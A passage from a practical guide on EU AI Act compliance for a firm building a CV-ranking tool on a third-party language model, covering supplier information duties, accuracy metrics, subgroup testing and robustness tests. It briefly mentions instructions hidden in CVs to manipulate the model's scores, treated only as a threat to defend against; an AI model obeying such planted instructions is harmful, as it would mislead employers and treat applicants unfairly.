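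Schnurr would also limit which suppliers have duties under Article 25(4). Only suppliers with a direct contract *concerning* the high-risk system would have them, and suppliers could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk use in their terms. That prohibition would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses, or that knew of and accepted such a use. Without these limits on the duties, Schnurr argues, obligations designed for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might stop serving high-risk customers, including those in medicine.

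The wording of the Act doesn't support a general exclusion. Article 25(2) has an exception for providers that ruled out high-risk use, but Article 25(4) does not. The legislators rewrote parts of both paragraphs in July 2026, a month after Schnurr's paper, but kept this difference. Still, the Act can hardly require a supplier to sign an agreement supporting a use that the supplier has banned and doesn't know about. Whatever Article 25(4) means, an integrator that violates a model's terms of use risks losing access to the model.

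Schnurr's phrase "concerning that system" could matter more to an ordinary customer. A firm that opened an API account with a credit card has a contract with the model provider, but the contract doesn't mention CVs. If Schnurr's reading prevails, the firm might have no claim under Article 25(4). It can easily reduce this risk by telling the model provider in writing what the system does, that it is high-risk and when it will go on sale, and by keeping the reply.

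Trade secrets are also disputed. Article 25(5) expressly protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3, but not under paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, because paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and requires no disclosure. Suppliers can still rely on the recital, under which sharing should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. An integrator is unlikely to obtain source code or weights by relying on this omission.

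Schnurr suggests that how suppliers share information should depend on its sensitivity. They would publish general facts, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party that checks it. The Act provides no separate legal basis for using an authority or a third party in this way. A contract could arrange the third-party check, but sending information to an authority instead of the integrator would change who is owed the duty and would need official guidance.

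The underlying disagreement is about who should bear the burden. A model provider with thousands of business customers could receive thousands of questionnaires, many of them vague. Schnurr would let the provider decline requests that are not necessary for a specific obligation, and would let integrators ask for more information about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks. The firm with the ranking tool would then have a strong claim to information, because the model produces the score. Several of these limits would benefit suppliers, including Microsoft, a CERRE member that contributed to the series.

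Earlier critics put more weight on the integrator's need. Schnurr cites observers who concluded that providers of high-risk systems in complex value chains cannot fully comply on their own. Among them are Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, who examined the value chain in a 2022 paper for the think tank CEPS, when the Act was still a proposal. Schnurr accepts that suppliers must at least provide whatever is relevant to compliance and the integrator can't reasonably obtain itself, and that unequal bargaining power may prevent contracts from achieving this.

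That minimum helps show what the firm should negotiate for. The firm can itself measure how well the tool ranks CVs, as Schnurr also notes. But it can't discover from outside whether the provider's engineers plan to change the serving software next month, or whether another customer has reported a fault with long documents. Information about changes, faults and their causes is therefore more useful to the firm than another benchmark score.

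### A request list for the ranking tool

In the list below, "owed" means that Article 53(1)(b) already requires the model provider to supply the item. "Negotiable" means that Article 25(4) will give the firm grounds to ask, but the result depends on the contract. "Unlikely" means that the provider will probably refuse because of secrecy, security or cost. These labels are judgments about a typical large model provider, and a big customer may get more.

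| Request | Why the firm needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | To check that scoring text is a use the model provider foresaw | Owed |
| Acceptable use policy | To check that the policy permits hiring tools | Owed |
| Written confirmation that the policy permits this tool | To prevent a later dispute or loss of access | Negotiable |
| Maximum input and output size | To stop the API from cutting off or rejecting long CVs | Owed |
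| Architecture and number of parameters | For the technical documentation, with little effect on testing | Owed, but expect a trade secret objection to exact figures |
| Type and origin of training data, and how it was curated | To identify weak languages and possible sources of bias | Owed in general terms |
| Whether a named public CV collection was in the training data | To judge whether a good result on that collection means anything | Unlikely |
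| Known limitations in scoring or comparing texts | To decide what to test and what to warn employers about | Owed in general terms, negotiable in detail |
| Evaluation results by language, with the test method | To compare with the firm's own results in English and German | Negotiable, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Results by sex, age or disability on hiring tasks | To find unfair differences early | Negotiable if they exist, but the firm must run its own tests anyway |
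| Permission and enough capacity to run the full test set regularly | To repeat tests without breaching usage limits | Negotiable |
| Log probabilities for the score | To detect applicants whose score could easily have been different | Negotiable, and simple if the API already offers them |
| Advance notice of changes to the weights | To retest before employers see new rankings | Negotiable |
| Notice of changes to hidden instructions, filters or serving software | To explain shifts in scores under an unchanged model name | Unlikely in full; ask for notice of changes expected to affect outputs |
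| Logs of the firm's own requests | To investigate a complaint from an applicant | Negotiable, if the model provider keeps them |
| A named contact and a reply time for incidents | To act before more employers use faulty rankings | Negotiable |
| Security weaknesses that affect document processing | To defend against instructions hidden in CVs | Negotiable as a summary, unlikely in detail |
| Weights, or the full text of hidden instructions | To examine the model directly | Unlikely |

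Each request should name the obligation it serves, because a general questionnaire is easier to dismiss. "Please send all information on accuracy and bias" may get only a link to a marketing page. A better request would be: "Our tool scores English and German CVs for shop jobs. Article 13 requires us to tell employers what accuracy to expect. Do you know of any difference in how the model scores equivalent texts in the two languages?" The model provider can answer that in a paragraph without disclosing how it trained the model.

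The firm should also ask the supplier to volunteer some information, because the firm can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Schnurr recommends that agreements require suppliers both to answer requests and to volunteer information, and that they set out what happens when a supplier cannot or will not answer. For the ranking tool, a clause might let the firm leave the contract without penalty if the supplier doesn't answer a question about a serious fault within ten working days.

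### After a refusal

If the model provider refuses a request, the firm should first ask for the reason in writing, since the remedy depends on it. If the provider cites trade secrets, the firm can offer a confidentiality agreement or accept a summary. If the provider doubts that the information is necessary, the firm can cite the relevant obligation and explain what it has already tried to measure. If the provider has signed the code and the request concerns necessary information about the model, the firm can also remind it of the 14-day promise.

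If the missing item belongs to the Article 53 documentation, the firm, as an integrator, can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must identify the model provider, describe the facts and explain which provision the provider breached. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It has had this power since August 2026.

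Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now also lead to fines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the obligations of "providers and operators" under those paragraphs to Article 99(4), which sets a ceiling of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. National authorities normally impose these fines, and in hiring cases they can do so only for breaches after the duties begin in December 2027.

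The new point also applies to integrators. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, and the amendment extends the lower limit to somewhat larger firms. A small integrator with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk at most €120,000 for failing to make an agreement with its supplier, while a model company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

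The new point may not cover every supplier. A company that provides a general-purpose model is a "provider" under the Act's definitions, but a firm that only labels data or hosts software may be neither a provider nor an operator, even though Article 25(4) requires it to sign an agreement.

Even a successful complaint may come too late for the product. An investigation could easily run past the launch date, and any fine goes to the public budget rather than the firm. The firm therefore has to decide what it can responsibly sell without the information. It might test the tool more heavily where the model provider gave no information, restrict the intended purpose to English CVs because the provider wouldn't discuss the model's performance in German, or switch to a provider that answers. If it still can't show an appropriate level of accuracy, it shouldn't sell the tool, because Article 15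 makes no exception for an uncooperative supplier.

The technical documentation should include the firm's request, the provider's reply and what the firm did in response. A national authority that later examines the ranking tool can ask the AI Office to obtain documentation from the model provider, including items the provider does not have to give integrators. The authority could then know more about the model than the firm that signed the declaration, and the correspondence would show that the firm had asked for information.

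## Measure accuracy and declare it

Of the duties in Article 15, accuracy is the easiest for an integrator to meet without access to the model. The article applies to the finished system, which the integrator can test directly. Even without the model provider's cooperation, the firm can run a thousand applications through the ranking tool, compare the results with careful human judgments and count the errors. Schnurr's paper on information sharing accepts that the system's provider can "in principle" test the final system independently.

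Such a test is weaker when the model is closed, for two reasons. First, the test material may be in the hidden training data, which would make the tool look better than it is. Good test design can remove most of this problem. Second, the test shows how many errors the tool makes but not why, and better test design does little about that. If the tool gives low scores to applicants with foreign school certificates, the firm can notice the pattern, reword the prompt and test again. But it can't trace the cause, so it can't be sure the new prompt will help with certificates it hasn't tested.

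### Define the decision and choose metrics

The Act does not define accuracy, and Schnurr (2025), in an earlier CERRE paper, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, contrasts two meanings. In technical standards, accuracy is usually the closeness of a result to the true value. The Commission used a broader meaning when it asked the European standards bodies for an accuracy standard, namely a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Under that meaning, speed or completeness can also count. Schnurr would choose among such criteria based on the risks, so response time matters in a connected car but hardly matters for a tool that ranks applications overnight.

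The firm has to define a decision that can be right or wrong, because a score of 72 by itself is neither. For a shop job, it could list criteria such as weekend availability and some customer experience, and treat a score of 60 or more as a judgment that the applicant meets them. The tool is then correct about an application if careful human assessors reach the same conclusion.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to accuracy in December 2025. Much of it is for firms that train their own models, but its advice on metrics also applies to those that use a closed model. The provider should derive metrics from the system's intended purpose and the risks it has identified. For the ranking tool, the main risk is that a qualified applicant is ranked too low for any recruiter to see.

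Suppose the firm tests the tool on 1,000 applications, of which 300 meet the criteria and 700 do not. The tool correctly classifies 240 of the 300 and 630 of the 700, or 870 in total.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all applications judged correctly | 870 / 1,000 | 87.0% |
| Recall: share of qualified applicants the tool recognises | 240 / 300 | 80.0% |
| Precision: share of applicants above the line who are qualified | 240 / 310 | 77.4% |
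| Accuracy of a tool that rejects everybody | 700 / 1,000 | 70.0% |

The last row is a trivial baseline, which AESIA recommends for putting a metric in context, though not as the only comparison. Against it, 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Recall, the metric closest to the main risk, shows that the tool overlooked one in five qualified applicants. Schnurr also recommends reporting several metrics because each measures something different.

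None of these figures measures how well the list is ordered. The area under the ROC curve does, by giving the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AESIA's example of a system that ranks employees for promotion uses discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for good candidates near the top. Each qualified person in position *i* adds 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) to the total. If the qualified applicants in a list of five are in positions 1, 3 and 4, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 1.93. The best possible order would give 2.13, so the list achieves 91% of the ideal. The firm needs complete lists of applicants for some vacancies to calculate this.

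How recruiters use the tool also matters. Schnurr cites the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which recommends that accuracy measures take account of people and AI working together. A small trial in which recruiters use the ranked lists would show how far down they read and whether they notice a strong applicant whom the tool ranked thirty-fifth.

### Build the reference test set

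The reference test set should contain real applications for the kinds of job, employer and language that the instructions for use will cover. The firm can get them from pilot customers, if data protection law allows it, and should remove names and contact details that the tool doesn't need. It should choose the applications at random, because hand-picked ones tend to be tidier than typical ones.

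A random sample may contain too few cases from small groups, so the firm can deliberately include more of them and then weight the results by each group's share of real applications. If the tool is right on 90% of English applications and 80% of German ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives an accuracy of 85%. But if nine in ten real applications are in English and the rest are in German, employers will see an accuracy of 89%.

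Past hiring decisions make poor labels because they include any prejudice in the employer's choices, and a rejected applicant may have been qualified. Two trained assessors from outside the team that wrote the prompt should instead judge each application against the written criteria, without seeing each other's answers or the tool's score. A third person decides where they disagree.

The disagreement rate is worth reporting because it limits what the test can show. Suppose the two assessors agree on 880 of the 1,000 applications and each marks 30% as qualified. They would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71. A tool that matches the final labels 87% of the time agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Improvements beyond that would be hard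 to measure until the firm had made its criteria clearer.

To keep the test out of the model's training data, the firm should use unpublished applications, preferably written after the model's release. AESIA advises providers to report the benchmarks that researchers commonly use, but these are the tests most likely to be in a closed model's training data. Every test run also sends the applications to the model provider, so the contract should rule out training on the firm's inputs, and the firm should never send the labels.

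The firm can also spoil the test by tuning its prompt on the test set. Rewriting a prompt until the results improve resembles training, so the prompt will look better on that data than it is. AESIA's rule for model settings, to tune on one set of data and measure on another, applies to prompts too. In its example of a system that detects false police reports, the developers compute a digital fingerprint of each text to ensure that no report appears in two sets. For job applications, the firm should also match by applicant, since someone who applies to two shops may change one sentence of the CV, giving it a new fingerprint.

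### Does Article 10(6) limit the data duties to test data?

Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine it for bias and gaps. An integrator cannot show that a closed model's training data meets these rules, but under Article 10(6) they apply "only to the testing data sets" when a firm develops a system without "techniques involving the training of AI models".

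It is uncertain whether this covers a firm that calls a model somebody else trained. The firm trains nothing and uses only testing data, and paragraph 1, in the European Union's amended text, applies the quality criteria to training, validation and testing data "whenever such data sets are used". However, the ranking tool plainly depends on a trained model, and paragraph 6 may have been meant for systems that follow rules written by people, which the Act also covers. Schnurr's list of information that suppliers might share for Article 10 includes details of their training data, which suggests that an integrator should be concerned with more than its own test set. The legislators updated both paragraphs in July 2026 without settling the question.

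The narrower reading of Article 10 is better. If the article made integrators responsible for the training data of general-purpose models, hardly any high-risk system could use a closed model, yet Articles 25 and 53 contain detailed rules to help firms do that. A national authority might still disagree, so the firm should record that it relies on Article 10(6) and why. It should also add to the file what the model provider disclosed about the origin and curation of its training data. This takes little work and gives the firm documentation to show if an authority rejects its reading.

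The exception applies only while the integrator does no training. If it fine-tunes the model on past applications, those applications become training data and must meet the quality criteria, even though the fine-tuning is far too small to make the integrator a model provider.

### Run the test and calculate the margin

The same application can get different scores on different days, or even within the same minute. Setting the API's randomness control to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it, because the serving software can round numbers differently from one request to the next. The firm should run the whole test set several times and decide beforehand which result it will report.

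Suppose the firm runs the set five times and gets 868, 871, 870, 874 and 867 correct judgments. The median is 870. The total barely changes, but 41 applications score above the line in some runs and below it in others, so the outcome for those applicants depends partly on luck. The firm could have the tool send each borderline application to the model three times and use the middle score, or mark it as borderline for the recruiter. It must then test the tool with that change, since that is the version it will sell.

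Another 1,000 applications would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of applications and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.87 and *n* = 1,000, this becomes (0.8719 ± 0.0209) / 1.0038, which gives an interval from 84.8% to 88.9%.

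A simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer here but fails for small groups. If the tool judged all 20 applications in a group correctly, the simpler formula would give 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval would run from 83.9% to 100%.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. Solved for *n*, it gives the number of cases needed for a margin of ± *d*:

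n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

For a margin of two percentage points at 87% accuracy, the required sample size *n* is 3.8416 × 0.1131 / 0.0004, or 1,087 applications. A margin of five points needs 174 and a margin of one point needs 4,345, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. A firm that can't estimate its accuracy in advance can plan with *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest sample, 2,401 applications for a margin of two points. Running the same 1,000 applications five times doesn't increase the sample size, because the answers still cover only 1,000 people.

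These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Applications for the same vacancy share a job description, so an unusual description can cause errors in all of them. Suppose the firm had taken 50 applications from each of 20 vacancies, and the correlation between errors within a vacancy was only 0.02. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 1,000 applications would be equivalent to about 505 independent ones, and the margin would grow from two points to almost three. It is better to take a few applications from each of several hundred vacancies, and to keep separate complete lists for testing the order.

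The interval also leaves out errors in the labels, a test set that doesn't resemble real use, and any later change to the model.

### Test subgroups

A tool can be accurate overall and still work badly for one group, and Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If 100 of the applicants in the test set are over 55 and the tool judges 87 of them correctly, the interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, so the tool may be wrong about anywhere from 8% to 21% of older applicants. A margin of two points would again require about 1,087 applications, all from that group.

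Recall is even harder to measure. If 30 of the 100 older applicants are qualified and the tool recognises 24, recall is 80%, the same as for all applicants, but the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. A firm that finds "no significant difference" in a group this small has learned very little, and should report the interval and the number of cases.

Testing more groups makes a misleading result more likely. With ten independent groups and a 95% interval for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. The firm should name the groups it cares about before the test. AESIA lists the Bonferroni correction, which makes each individual test stricter, as one remedy.

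To sort results by group, the firm needs to know each person's group. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion and health, which includes most disabilities, are special categories that EU data protection law protects more strictly. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under several conditions. The firm may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must also restrict access and re-use, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

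The condition that no other party may receive or access the special-category data is a particular problem for a firm that works through an API. The firm should keep information about ethnicity or disability in its own table under a code, send the model only what the tool normally sends, and match the scores to the table afterwards. However, a CV that mentions a disability itself contains such data, and it is unclear whether a model provider that processes the CV on the firm's behalf counts as another party. The firm can avoid this issue by writing pairs of synthetic CVs that differ only in a detail such as a sign-language certificate, and comparing their scores. This shows whether the detail changes the score, but not how accurate the tool is for real disabled applicants.

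### Using another model as grader

If two assessors each spend six minutes on each of 1,000 applications, labelling takes 200 hours. Having a second language model check the tool's judgements could reduce that time, but model graders can favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and text from their own model family. If the grader and the ranking tool both undervalue foreign certificates, the grader will miss the errors the firm most needs to find.

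The firm can measure a grader's errors on applications that people have already labelled. Suppose the tool makes 870 correct judgments and 130 wrong ones, and the grader accepts 818 of the correct ones and 52 of the wrong ones. The grader's count of correct judgments is then 870, which is the right total, even though it missed 40% of the errors and rejected 52 correct judgments.

That match would not hold if the tool's accuracy changed. If true accuracy fell to 80%, the grader would accept 94% of the correct judgments and 40% of the wrong ones, and would report 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 83.2%. A seven-point fall would therefore appear as a fall of less than four points. The firm can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the grader accepts wrong judgments (0.40) from the reported figure and dividing by the difference between the two acceptance rates (0.54), which gives (0.832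 − 0.40) / 0.54 = 80%. But the correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. They may differ for new kinds of application, and a grader reached through an API can change without notice, as can the model it grades.

Human labels should therefore remain the basis of the declared figure. A grader is more useful for picking doubtful cases out of thousands of new applications for a person to review, as long as the person also checks a random sample of the cases the grader approved.

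### What level is appropriate?

The Act sets no accuracy threshold, so the firm has to justify its own. Schnurr (2025) derives a minimum from the generally acknowledged state of the art, interpreted as the alternatives commonly available for the same task. That minimum is the average accuracy of people, or of a conventional technical system if one is in common use and is more accurate than people.

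Other AI systems also serve as a comparison once they are established, but one exceptional product should not immediately make all its competitors unlawful. Schnurr would let an authority treat a less accurate system as inadequate only if the higher level of accuracy has existed for a reasonable period and the gap is significant. A system below the minimum could still be acceptable if its provider proves that it brings important benefits to society that outweigh the risks.

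Schnurr argues against requiring an AI system to be more accurate than people to make up for new risks such as its opacity. This is partly because such different risks and benefits don't simply cancel out, and partly because the Act's recitals refer to the state of the art, not to an improvement on it.

To apply the test, the firm could measure recruiters' accuracy by asking them to judge the same 1,000 applications at their normal working speed. If they match the final labels in 840 cases, the minimum is 84%, and the tool's 87% appears to meet it. But the recruiters' interval, 81.6% to 86.1%, overlaps with the tool's. Because both judged the same applications, the firm should use a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the applications that one got right and the other got wrong. The firm can use the same paired test to compare two versions of the tool.

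Recruiters' average accuracy is a weak standard in some ways. If recruiters often overlook older applicants, a tool that overlooks them just as often will pass. Recruiters also make different mistakes from one another, so an applicant rejected by one employer may succeed at another. A tool sold to fifty employers may repeat the same mistake at all of them. The ranking tool should therefore at least match recruiters on overall accuracy, and the firm should also set separate limits for recall and for each subgroup.

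The firm should set these limits before the test. It might require the lower end of the interval to reach 84% overall and 82% for each named group. At 87% accuracy, the tool passes the overall limit with a lower end of 84.8%, but a group of 100 applications fails with 79.0%. A group needs about 230 applications at that accuracy to reach 82%, so the firm should calculate the group sizes before anyone starts labelling.

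For some systems, there is no true answer or earlier method to compare with. Schnurr suggests judging case by case whether such a system is accurate enough to avoid creating risks for the people concerned. Schnurr also notes that a high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular output is correct, and recommends showing users how uncertain each output is. The ranking tool could use log probabilities to flag an applicant whose score of 72 might easily have been 58.

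All this is one scholar's proposal, from another project that CERRE member companies supported or advised. Schnurr suggests that meeting the benchmark could create a presumption of conformity, but currently only harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications can do that.

### The missing accuracy standard

No harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet, and the subject of the draft meant to become one has changed. The European committee for AI standards began work on that draft, prEN 18229-2, in 2025, when it covered accuracy and robustness together. Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, *AI trustworthiness framework*. AESIA's guide, published a month earlier, names the draft as the future basis for evaluating both.

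By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 of the series as "Transparency" and did not mention an accuracy part. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, work on a separate Part 4 for accuracy and Part 5 for robustness began on 4 August. The committee has evidently moved both subjects out of Part 2.

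DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an English draft due in January 2027, but the description beneath that title now concerns transparency. A firm that orders this draft for its accuracy rules will probably get the wrong document.

DIN lists no draft of Part 4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector, so Part 4 is unlikely to contain a threshold for recruitment tools. The committee can reuse material from the earlier draft, but it still has to publish a new one, collect comments and hold a vote. The Commission must then publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal before anyone can rely on it for a presumption of conformity. Finishing by December 2027 is possible but would leave firms little time to apply the standard.

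Outsiders have trouble following how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

For now, the firm can draw on international standards work. AESIA refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification for measuring classification performance. Portail Qualité lists a broader successor in development, along with ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating systems that process natural language. Following these documents does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act, but it helps show that the firm's method reflects the state of the art.

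### Write the result into the documents

Four points of Annex IV determine where the results belong in the technical documentation:

| Point of Annex IV | What it requires | Entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2(g) | Testing procedures, test data and its main characteristics, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | How the firm sampled and labelled the 1,000 applications, the assessors' agreement, all five runs, and the signed report |
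| 3 | Capabilities and limitations, including accuracy for specific groups and the overall expected level | 87.0% overall, 80.0% recall, and results with intervals for each group |
| 4 | Why the metrics suit the system | Why recall and the order of the list matter more here than accuracy alone |
| 9 | How the provider will evaluate performance after sale | When the firm will repeat the test and who will review the result |

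The file should also contain unfavourable results, and the prompt, settings and exact model name behind each run.

The instructions for use are for employers, who need the result in a form they can act on. The ranking tool's instructions might read:

> We tested this tool in September 2027 on 1,000 English and German applications for entry-level shop jobs. It agreed with independent assessors on 87.0% of them (95% interval: 84.8% to 88.9%). It gave a low score to one in five applicants who met the criteria, so recruiters should also read low-scoring applications. We had only 100 cases for applicants over 55, so accuracy for this group could be anywhere between 79.0% and 92.2%. We have not tested the tool for other jobs or languages.

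If the firm declared only that the tool is "87% accurate", recruiters wouldn't learn that it overlooks qualified people, the one fact that should change how they work. The September test alone can't establish what accuracy to expect in future, but the firm can state the accuracy below which it will warn customers or withdraw the tool, and how often it will check. It should also name the model version it tested, because the figures apply only to that version with that prompt and those settings.

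## Test robustness from the outside

The firm measured 87% accuracy for its ranking tool on readable applications from honest applicants, with an API that answered every request. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 cover what happens when those conditions fail, and the possible problems need different tests. An applicant's score may change just because the CV lists education before work experience. The API may go down or return a sentence where the software expects a number. Somebody may also write an application to manipulate the score.

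The firm can check how steady the scores are by calling the model repeatedly. Faults are easier to test because the firm can cause them itself without calling the model. Manipulation is the hardest to test because applicants choose the input and have a reason to look for one that gets them a better score.

Work on the European robustness standard began only in August 2026, so for now the firm has to use a test method from another source. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical tests, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Developers must name the perturbations and set the thresholds in advance, and justify both. The draft also distinguishes conditions inside a system's intended domain from those outside it. For software that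 transcribes German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. For the ranking tool, a German CV full of English job titles is inside the domain and a Polish CV is outside, but the firm should still test a few Polish CVs because some employer will upload one.

### A test plan for the ranking tool

The firm could take 200 applications at random from its reference test set, plus 50 that scored close to the pass line of 60, and report the results for the two groups separately. The thresholds below are examples.

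| Test | What the firm does | Result it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Sends each request six times | The same side of the line every time for at least 95% of applications |
| Order | Moves education above work experience, or languages above education | Score within 5 points |
| Prompt wording | Rewords the criteria three ways, and describes the job as three different employers would | The same side of the line |
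| File format | Submits the same CV as a PDF, a Word file, a two-column layout and a scan | Score within 5 points, or a notice that the file is unreadable |
| Language | Has a professional translate CVs between English and German | Score within 5 points, and no average loss for either language |
| Combination | Submits scanned, two-column CVs in German | As for each change alone |
| Lost connection | Cuts the connection in mid-request, delays the reply, exceeds the usage limit | Every application reaches the recruiter exactly once |
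| Malformed reply | Replaces the reply with a sentence, an empty message, a refusal or the number 720 | No invented score, and the application goes to the recruiter unranked |

Testing other wordings of the prompt is useful even though applicants never see it, because each employer writes its own job description, which forms part of the prompt. If scores vary widely between equivalent wordings, they depend on an arbitrary choice. The firm can test the lost connection and the malformed reply with a small program that imitates the API. These tests cost almost nothing, and the firm can repeat them before every release.

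Changes meant to be harmless should not alter the score a CV deserves. In its companion guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) tests a system that detects false police reports by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report. On a CV, the same method could turn "managed a shop" into "visited a shop", which should lower the score. The firm's assessors should therefore label both the original and altered CVs, without knowing which is which.

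AESIA recommends that providers of high-risk systems verify both local robustness, which concerns small changes around tested examples, and global robustness, which is a guarantee for every possible input. A firm that uses a model through an API can check only local robustness. However, in AESIA's example of a system that ranks employees for promotion, the provider finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical tests instead. A firm with a closed model can cite that example when it explains its choice of method.

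### A consistency score

Average accuracy can hide a lot of variation in individual results. Suppose the firm sends 100 applications six times each. The tool judges 60 of them correctly and 4 wrongly in every run. It judges each of the remaining 36 wrongly just once, with six of these errors in each run. Every run then has ten errors, so the firm could truthfully report 90% accuracy in six tests in a row, even though 36 of the 100 applicants got different results on different runs.

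A consistency score makes this visible. Let *n* be the number of runs and *a* the number in which an application scored above the line. The probability that *k* of those runs, picked at random, all gave the same result is

[ C(a, k) + C(n − a, k) ] / C(n, k)

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*, and is zero if *a* is smaller than *k*. The firm averages this over all applications. For an application with a five-to-one split, the probability is 10/15 for two runs and 5/15 for four.

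| Runs compared (*k*) | Same result every time | Correct result every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 76% | 72% |
| 6 | 64% | 60% |

The figure for two runs is the most useful for employers and applicants. Here, it means that about 12 applicants in 100 would move across the cutoff if the employer ran the ranking again. Larger values of *k* are better for comparing two versions of the tool, because they magnify small differences. The firm should also report how many of the top 20 applicants stay in the top 20, since a recruiter may read no further. It should never report consistency alone, because a tool that gives everybody a score of 50 is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between applicants.

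Google researchers measured this effect in current models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

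If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The measured figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right in some runs. Repeated calls would show which answers vary, but only labelled test cases can identify the constant errors.

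Small differences in accuracy also became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure. An integrator that chooses between models on accuracy alone could easily miss the larger gap. A correct answer to one rewording is also weak evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly. Among the 12 best models, in most of the groups with any failure, the model failed only on one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly in every run.

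None of these percentages applies directly to CVs, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only groups and 64% to 89% on groups with images. That is a reason to extract the text from a scanned CV before sending it, if the software can do so reliably. When the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before it answered, its score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, although some other models' scores hardly changed. A firm that lowers this setting to save money has to repeat its consistency test.

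The study also shows that harmless variations are hard to write. An audit removed 115 of 251 question groups because of ambiguous wording, faulty reference answers or grading, or variants that changed the task. The firm should expect to discard many of its altered CVs for the same reasons.

### What a clean test cannot rule out

Sampling gives a good estimate of typical behaviour and a poor one of rare failures. Suppose the firm counts it as a serious failure if a clearly qualified applicant scores below 10, and finds no such case among 1,000 applications. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

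p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,951 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3 |

One failure in 1,000 trials would raise the highest plausible rate from 0.30% to about 0.47%. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 applications, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and people would have to check the results.

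Like the accuracy interval, this calculation requires independent, realistic cases and an unchanged model. Its most important assumption is that inputs arrive at random. A failure-causing input that occurs once in ten million ordinary applications would almost certainly not appear in the test, but an applicant who knew about it could use it every time and tell others. Random trials therefore cannot put a limit on what deliberate manipulation can achieve, however many of them succeed.

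### The argument over access

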